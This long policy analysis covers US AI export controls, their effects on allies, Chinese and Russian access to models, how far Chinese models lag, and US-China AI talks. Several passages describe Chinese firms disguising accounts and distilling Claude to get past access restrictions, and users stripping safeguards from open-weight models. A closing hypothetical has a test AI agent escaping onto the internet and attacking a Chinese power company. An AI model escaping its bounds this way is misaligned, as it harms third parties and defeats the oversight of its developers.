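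The order surprised South Korea's government. Two days later, *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄* (최, 2026) reported that officials were still trying to establish what had happened. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports calls for South Korea to build its own foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt, and to use its position in the chip industry as leverage. South Korea has more leverage than most countries because Samsung and SK hynix are among the largest suppliers of the memory chips in AI hardware. Using that leverage would be risky, though, because American AI companies are among the best customers for those chips.

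India doesn't seem to have made a public request to Washington. It has looked for partners elsewhere, and President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian AI effort at an event in Nice that June. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy argues that the US government's role in choosing early users makes early access a competitive asset and leaves companies elsewhere less certain about when they will get a model. Even if Washington never repeats the June order, an Indian software company might get each new model a month or two after its American competitors.

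The Gulf states have mostly wanted chips, and they have agreed to American conditions to get them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Chatham House also mentions American-backed data centres in the UAE. It is harder for the US government to cut off the use of chips already installed abroad than access to a model hosted in the United States, though it can refuse to supply replacement chips.

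### Data centres in five countries

The November 2026 rule on rented chips also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish evidence for each country. Singapore is a regional centre for distributing technology, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, so many chips pass through them for ordinary reasons. The seven companies BIS added to the Entity List in November, including Megaspeed, were all in these three countries, so the case against Indonesia and Brazil is harder to assess.

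Suppose a Malaysian company has a data centre with 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips and rents 3,000 of them to Chinese companies. The rule's threshold for Chinese and Russian customers is about 750 such chips, so the company would have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. It could instead cut its Chinese rentals to the threshold, but it would then have to find other customers for about 2,250 chips. If it did neither, it would risk losing its supply of new chips.

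The Malaysian company might manage without Chinese customers if others would pay a similar price. Demand for computing power is strong, but those customers could also choose an American-owned competitor next door, which is exempt from the new destination licence. The Malaysian company's supplier needs one even if the company has never had a Chinese customer. If licences take months, foreign customers may prefer the American competitor.

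Singapore was already unhappy with Washington's handling of the Megaspeed inquiry. All five governments can ask for changes to the rule during the comment period, which ends in January. They could also try to show that they have improved their checks on chip buyers, but BIS has not said what a country must do to come off the list.

### National models and Chinese ones

Many governments and companies responded to the June order by promising to rely less on American AI. Some of the resulting models are built on Chinese technology:

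| Country or city | Response | Underlying technology |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware | Mainly British companies |
| France | Model for the government | Mistral, a French developer |
| Singapore | National model | Alibaba's Qwen |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think model | Qwen |
| Rio de Janeiro | City government's open model | Qwen |

Most of these efforts began before the order. Rio's city government published its model on June 14, and Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. The city may well have chosen the date to make a point, but it could not have built a model in the two days after the order was issued on the evening of June 12. The same goes for the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 on June 13 and advertised "borderless access", and for the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free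 from the risk of export controls. The order did help all three market their models.

Britain's £1.6 billion consists of a £500 million fund for AI companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The British money is well under 1 per cent of that, so it won't buy a competitor to Mythos. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that Britain could train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions". That may be enough for a useful public-service model, but probably not for one that could replace the models Britain lost in June.

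The British minister said the money had a different aim, to gain "leverage" by making things other countries need, such as new kinds of AI chip. This seems more realistic for a country of Britain's size. Leverage would give the US government a reason to hesitate before imposing a ban, though it would not keep a hospital's software running during one.

Downloading a Chinese open-weight model is much cheaper than building one, and no government can switch it off. These advantages also attracted American companies. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told The Verge that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models so they could keep working whatever the administration did.

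OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures don't show that most of the world's AI use is now Chinese, because they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that run a downloaded model themselves. OpenRouter also counts tokens, so a cheap model that people use for bulk work can have a large share even if it earns little. Some of OpenRouter's customers are American, so the figures don't measure use in other countries alone.

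Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figures on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the growth must have come before the order. Price and quality explain the growth better than fear of losing access does. The order may have added to the growth since then, but these figures can't show it.

Replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one also has drawbacks. In the House of Lords, Tarassenko said Britain should not rely on Chinese open models "for obvious reasons". A British company that relied on them would, like Russian companies, have no control over whether Chinese developers publish newer models.

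### What the American export programme offers

The Trump administration is trying to counter Chinese competition abroad through the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of American companies can offer foreign buyers complete packages that include chips, models, data centre equipment, security measures and applications.

A buyer would get a working system from a single group of suppliers, perhaps with cheaper finance. That could be worth a lot to a country without its own AI industry. But the government's help, such as federal credit and faster licensing, goes to the American sellers, and every package has to comply with US export controls. A foreign ministry that had bought a package containing Fable 5 would therefore have lost the model on June 12 like everyone else.

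In September and October 2025 the United States signed memoranda on technology cooperation, including AI, with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Organisations in all three countries still lost access eight or nine months later.

At the G7 summit in June, allies and American officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models, but they have not announced one. Around the same time, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would not give the allies Anthropic's strongest models. Chatham House warns that a scheme limited to certain countries would add to fears of a security gap between those with access and those without. Even a narrow scheme would help its members if it gave them clear conditions and some notice before a cut-off.

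A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate access guarantees with the US government instead of relying on commercial contracts. This makes sense because a contract with Anthropic could not have obliged the company to break American law. But a guarantee that covered emergencies would be a large concession for Washington. In June Lutnick did not promise lasting access even to the American organisations he approved. Allies have a better chance of being promised advance warning or a quick review after a cut-off. The paper also recommends spending on basic security, which Britain can do without anyone's permission.

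### Setting terms or losing partners

The best argument for American conditions is that technology reaches China through third countries. Moonshot AI disguised most of its Claude accounts as Singaporean or Japanese, and Megaspeed may have passed chips on to China. A friendly government may not know that a company on its territory is passing on access. If Washington had no say over foreign users, its controls on China and Russia would be easy to avoid.

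The United States can also reasonably set conditions on access to a model like Mythos. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, concede that such a model could give a hostile user a real advantage in attacking banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Many partners seem willing to accept conditions. Japan asked for equal treatment but did not dispute Washington's right to decide, and the Gulf companies agreed to security requirements in return for chips. Anthropic's foreign partners had already accepted a vetted programme.

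Others counter that it is risky to depend on a supplier who can disappear overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser say foreign governments and businesses learned from the June order that American AI is a risk, and that Chinese and open models are the easiest alternatives. RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that the restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign sales. Chatham House adds that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence about dangerous models that everyone, including the United States, needs.

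Partners' actions were less dramatic than their politicians' statements. Japan's banks turned to Google, and Britain kept testing OpenAI's models. France moved some government work to French suppliers, but there is no good evidence that the order has led allied governments to switch from American models to Chinese ones. The leading American models are still better for the most demanding work, so a partner that stops using them gives up that advantage.

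The two arguments can be reconciled, because partners can plan around a strict condition if they know about it in advance, such as a limit on Chinese ownership or a duty to report who uses the model. SK Telecom had no published condition to meet, and Japan was still waiting for an explanation four days after the shutdown. Washington could fix both problems without restoring access for Chinese or Russian users.

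## Do the restrictions slow China and Russia down?

American restrictions have probably slowed at least two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but nobody has shown that the restrictions have lengthened America's lead. The clearest delay so far seems to result more from American companies' defences against distillation than from any government rule. Russia relies heavily on models that other countries publish, so a ban on using American ones harms it less.

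### What would count as success?

Whether the restrictions succeed can depend on how Washington judges them. It could ask whether Chinese models fall further behind American ones, or whether Chinese and Russian hackers, weapons designers and police do less harm, regardless of the American lead. It could also accept a delay of a few months, as long as the restrictions didn't hurt American companies, defenders and allies too much.

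Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did well on standard benchmarks but much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

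The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that collects Claude's answers gets few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, the filters limited a dangerous skill without doing much for the overall American lead.

The testers made this comparison with the American models' safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hacker with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

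A long lead doesn't prevent harm either. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also reported that month that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

A lead does offer time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) calls the gap a "preparation time", in which defenders who have the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. That time helps little if the defenders can't use the models, as happened for part of June.

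### How far behind are Chinese models?

In the most recent estimate, open-weight models trail closed models by three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

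This kind of figure depends on the day it is calculated. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, although Kimi had not got worse, and it will drop again when somebody publishes a better model. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since October 23, and counting from that date would make the lag at launch 52 days.

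Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. For example, the public had to wait two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to use a model of that class. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but the American lead is probably larger than the gap between released models.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, finds a longer lag. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It treats models like students taking the same exam, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is:

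p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

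DeepSeek's own results were much more favourable, placing its model level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains a lot of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A developer can tune its model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions may end up in the training data.

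Britain's AISI has reached results close to CAISI's, which a sceptic might distrust because CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI found the same on its short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, though it considers that evidence weaker.

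| Source and date | Chinese model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. These percentages make the gap sound smaller than it is. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 8 per cent below Fable 5.2, but that was still a gap of three months.

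Measuring the lag in months can also understate the gap in capability. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, but the best closed models improved sharply at hacking in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so CAISI still called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

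### Signs of delay in late 2026

On November 26, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its target of releasing its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month. In the version published by The Business Times, one person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai had then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule on rented chips could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

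The rule took effect on November 19, so it can hardly explain why a model due in November was already late. If the source is right, companies' own measures caused at least part of the delay, and the government's rule may add to it.

Moonshot is more vulnerable to the rule because it trains its models on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 from early to mid-2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

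Moonshot may already have lost some computing power because of the rule. According to 陳, The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

But Moonshot is adapting. It has begun to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to use, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). It is also renting more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The European rentals may not help for long, because the American rule applies to data centres worldwide.

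All these claims about delays come from unnamed insiders, as Cornelißen stresses, and neither company had commented. A developer that is behind schedule may also find it more comfortable to blame American restrictions than to admit to an engineering problem. Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all overseas computing, but the rule still allows small rentals, and BIS can approve larger ones.

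Models are often late for reasons other than the restrictions. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in August Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work.

A delay at two companies also doesn't necessarily lengthen the American lead, which depends on the best Chinese model from any developer. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23 to fill the gap left by its own delay. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion, so if that claim is true, the delay matters less than it seems.

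### Did the controls make China more efficient?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the restrictions may have sped China up. They say the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed over three years of tightening chip controls. In their view, denying Chinese companies the best chips may have forced them to build cheaper models that need less American technology, and then to give those models away.

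There is good evidence that Chinese models have become cheap to use. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By May 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The cost difference can be much larger when the comparison is with older American models. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

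Chinese developers also make substantial improvements to models they already have. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. According to the summary site 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have.

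None of this shows that the controls caused the efficiency. A Chinese start-up with little money would want cheap training even if it could buy any chip. A simpler explanation for Z.ai's success, given in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that the company is very good at its work and has been building these models since 2021. Distillation may have contributed too.

Kimi K3 is also a problematic example for the argument. If American chips abroad were crucial to its development, it shows that the controls had gaps, but it shows little about what Chinese developers can do without those chips.

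It isn't certain that the gap has narrowed. AISI says it has for hacking, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But in general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. In May, CAISI described a lead of roughly eight months as typical. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind and Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 at only 71.

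### What would settle the argument?

Measuring the effect of the restrictions would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any American chip and open accounts with Anthropic without disguising who they are. With that access, Chinese developers might have caught up completely, or they might have come to rely on American companies and fallen further behind. A lag of three to eight months is consistent with both possibilities.

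A Chinese lag does not prove that the restrictions work, because a developer can be months behind without facing any. Amazon faces no export controls at home, yet on December 3 its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon may have had other priorities.

Beijing's own policy makes the effect of the chip controls harder to judge. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials discouraged the country's laboratories from buying it, to create demand for Chinese chips, Graylin and Rosenwasser say. Some of the shortage is therefore China's choice. Even if the H200 sales make little difference to Chinese models, the developers may still have had a use for the chips.

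Over the next year, a few observations could help to tell the two accounts apart:

| What to watch | If restrictions hold China back | If restrictions spur China on |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and Chinese developers that rent less abroad | Moonshot falls behind the others | Moonshot keeps up with fewer chips, or Chinese ones |
| Skills that developers used to copy from Claude | Progress slows in those skills especially | Developers soon find other ways to teach them |
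| Computing needed to train a model of a given ability | Falls no faster in China than in America | Falls faster in China, especially after new controls |

The first comparison is probably the most useful, because the November rule affects some Chinese developers much more than others and has a clear starting date. The last comparison is the hardest to make, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used.

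To tell whether the restrictions slow China down, researchers need to track how fast Chinese models improve from one release to the next, as well as how far they lag behind American ones. The lag could grow because American developers sped up while Chinese ones carried on as before. Both accounts may be right about different periods. Losing rented chips could delay Kimi K4 by six months and still push Moonshot towards Chinese chips that Washington can't control.

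### Russia

Russia has no frontier developer, so the restrictions' effect on it depends mostly on how soon it can get a strong model from somebody else. A Russian company that Anthropic refuses to serve can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in December left it about three months behind a paying Claude customer in general ability. The October estimate suggests a lag of six or seven months for hacking.

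The company still needs chips to run the model. A model with 750 billion parameters needs about 750 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Ten H100s could hold that model, and about 40 could hold one with three trillion parameters. A Russian intelligence service could plausibly get that many, even if only from smugglers. A bank that wanted to serve millions of customers would need far more, so chip controls are likely to hinder widespread commercial use more than they hinder a small team of hackers.

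Blocking Russians from American models does little to hinder that team once a strong open-weight model is available. AISI explains that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run copies "on private systems beyond monitoring". In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that Western cyber agencies had good reason to believe they could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. The argument is about malicious users in general, but it applies to Russia too.

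There is little evidence about Russia. Cloud companies' figures show that Russian businesses use Chinese models heavily, and Anthropic found suspected Russian state hackers using Claude despite its ban. These cases show that Russians have access to capable models, but not how much more they would have done without the restrictions. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI don't provide that evidence, because they test what models can do rather than track who uses them.

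Pushing Russian hackers off American models could make the effect of the restrictions harder to measure. Anthropic could describe the suspected state hackers' work because they used Claude. If they moved to an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not see what they did, and a drop in reported cases might look like a success even if the hacking continued.

Washington may have more influence over Russia through China, because anything that delays Chinese developers also delays the Russians who use their models. If Kimi K4 is delayed until mid-2027, Russian users will have to wait for it too.

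## Do talks with Beijing and Moscow change the restrictions?

Talks with Beijing have delayed at least one American export control, but there is no public sign that they have led to anyone in China getting access to an American AI model. Talks with Moscow do not seem to have changed anything. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But on the day of their third meeting, a new American restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect.

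### Three meetings

The first meeting was in Beijing on May 14 and 15. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Chinese promises to buy aircraft and farm goods but does not mention AI. However, China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, calls this a resumption because officials had already held such talks under President Biden.

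*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead talks in mid-September. They were the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

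The third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, lasted about an hour, and accounts of it differ. In the Chinese readout, published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but the readout includes no agreed rule on AI.

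Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI), according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview, he described the understanding more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations. The broad version would require a person to take part each time an automated defence fired at an incoming missile, while the narrow version might apply only to something like an invasion or a large strike.

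BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not say what they would be. The phrase is not in the Chinese readout or in Bessent's remarks as Reuters reported them. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026), Trump promised at the Shenzhen gathering to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, so he probably did not have binding international rules in mind.

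Neither government appears to have published a signed text on AI from any of the three meetings. The evidence for each outcome is as follows:

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government dialogue | Announcement by China's Foreign Ministry |
| Washington, September | Dialogue and incident channel | Separate lists from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | AI should stay under human control | Xi's words in the Chinese readout |
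| Shenzhen, November | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent's description on television |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | Press report |

### "Super intelligence"

The White House said in September that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He has said all US documents will use the new term.

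China does not seem to have adopted the term "super intelligence". Its Foreign Ministry lists the new body as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Trump wants cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi talks about AI.

The difference could cause confusion, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, not AI in general. An American official who called Beijing about an "SI incident" might mean only that an ordinary AI model had malfunctioned.

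### The meeting with Putin

Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, in the first summit of the three countries. They issued a "Declaration Toward Peace", which analysts called vague, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* summed up the outcome as calls for world peace and fewer nuclear weapons.

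There is no public report that the three leaders discussed Russian access to American models or chips. Putin would gain little from access to American chatbots, because Russian companies can already download open-weight models. Chips would be worth more to Russia, but the American rule that took effect that day covers Russian companies too.

As part of a wider settlement with Moscow, the Treasury could lift its ban on IT services, and BIS could drop its licence requirement for business software. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could still refuse Russian customers.

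### What the trade truce covers

The clearest example of bargaining over technology controls is BIS's suspended rule on affiliates of companies on the Entity List. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, a month after BIS issued the rule. As part of a trade truce, the United States agreed to delay the rule until November 10, 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

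In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, as reported in Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). BIS then kept the affiliates rule on hold until January 10, 2027, the day the truce expires. China extended its own measures in parallel. These and the main technology controls stood as follows in early December:

| Control | Position | Part of the truce? |
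|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on affiliates of listed companies | Paused until January 10, 2027 | Yes |
| Chinese ban on exports of dual-use items to 16 US organisations | Paused for two months from November 10 | Yes |
| Some Chinese curbs on rare earth exports | Paused for two more months | Yes |
| US licences to sell H200 chips to China | Case by case since January 2026 | No public link |
| US ban on selling China more advanced chips | Kept | No |
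| US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Tightened on November 19 | No |

China has only partly suspended its export controls on 16 US organisations. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), sellers still have to apply for a licence to supply them with dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

The affiliates rule matters a lot to companies that sell ordinary goods to Chinese firms, but less for AI. Chinese companies already need a licence for advanced American chips, though an affiliate may get a more lenient review while the rule is on hold. The rule would probably not stop an affiliate from using a chatbot.

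It is harder to tell whether talks with Beijing led Trump to allow H200 sales to China. No published agreement links his decision to anything China did in return, but Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that Beijing's gains included an easing of the "technology embargo". Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so if Trump meant the sales as a concession, Beijing has made little use of it.

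### China's leverage

China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. At unofficial talks in October 2025, the American side recognised that Chinese controls on these metals affect the US semiconductor and defence industries, according to a text published by NCUSCR (2026), a committee that promotes contact between the two countries. The Chinese side acknowledged that such controls could reduce China's market share.

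In May, according to the White House, Beijing promised to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In September the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels". By November, Reuters reported, rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

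Beijing may be deliberately slow to fulfil its promises. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing has learned not to fulfil a promise all at once and will do it "step by step". Each unfinished promise gives Washington a reason to extend the truce, and with it the pause on the affiliates rule.

### A chip rule before the summit

The November rule on rented chips is the best evidence that Beijing cannot block American controls. BIS filed the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, after Trump had decided to go ahead with it despite Lutnick's warning of a trade war.

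Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng. On November 24, the day after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, China extended a pause on some of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States until January 27 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Beijing has promised to retaliate against chip curbs and may still do so, but so far Lutnick's prediction looks too pessimistic.

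However, the timing may have had little to do with diplomacy. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, when Trump was under pressure to act. Trump reportedly approved action against chip diversion in May, the month he visited Beijing, and again in August, the month before Xi came to Washington. Nothing followed either time, and diplomacy may also help explain why.

Washington therefore seems willing to bargain over some export controls, but there is no evidence that it has offered access to models. It would have little to offer, since the companies themselves imposed most of the bans on Chinese users. When Commerce officials discussed distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, they were complaining about it, not offering more access.

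### Should Washington bargain over security controls?

One view is that talks should never change the restrictions. A chip that is dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military is still dangerous if China buys more soybeans. The two sides' concessions are also unequal, because China can stop rare earth exports again, while Washington cannot get back chips it has already allowed to be sold. Bargaining over a control also makes it harder to persuade allies that its purpose is security. The two governments partly accept this principle, since they limited their new Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods".

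Chinese experts also object to this kind of bargaining. They urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. These experts want fewer controls, while American opponents of the bargaining want the controls to stay whatever Beijing offers.

A complete refusal to bargain is risky because a shortage of rare earths is also a security problem. If the Pentagon cannot get the metals it needs for weapons, delaying a rule about subsidiaries may be a reasonable concession. Trading away controls on the chips themselves is harder to defend.

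Others argue that limits agreed between rivals would protect both better than denying access to technology does. Export controls can slow a Chinese developer, but they do not determine what it publishes or how the Chinese military uses its models. The Center for American Progress (2026) wanted September's talks to address the risk of humans losing control of frontier models, which affects both countries regardless of who built the model. An analyst quoted in China Daily suggests limiting cooperation to shared risks, such as AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups, and says such cooperation "is not a concession". The analyst notes that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks during the Cold War while competing fiercely.

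Verification is the main weakness of this view. Satellites could count missile silos, but an outsider can't see whether an officer or a program chose a target. China-US Focus warns that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce, and considers a formal AI treaty unlikely soon. Unlike such agreements, refusing a chip licence doesn't require Washington to trust another government.

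Talks and restrictions can coexist. Bessent says the understanding on military decisions has nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead. The two would conflict if Beijing made safety talks conditional on looser chip controls. Washington would then have to decide whether the talks were worth loosening the controls.

### What a safety channel could do

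A safety channel could help with accidents, which access restrictions do little about. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that gets out onto the internet and starts breaking into a power company in Guangdong. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and help the power company recognise the agent's activity. Restrictions on Chinese users would not help, because nobody in China was using the agent.

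China could also use the channel to warn the United States, for example if a Chinese developer found that criminals were using its open-weight model to attack American hospitals. Before the September summit, officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. A more basic reason for scepticism, raised in China-US Focus, is that earlier crisis channels between the two countries have worked badly. A call would also be of little use if the other side thought the caller was lying.

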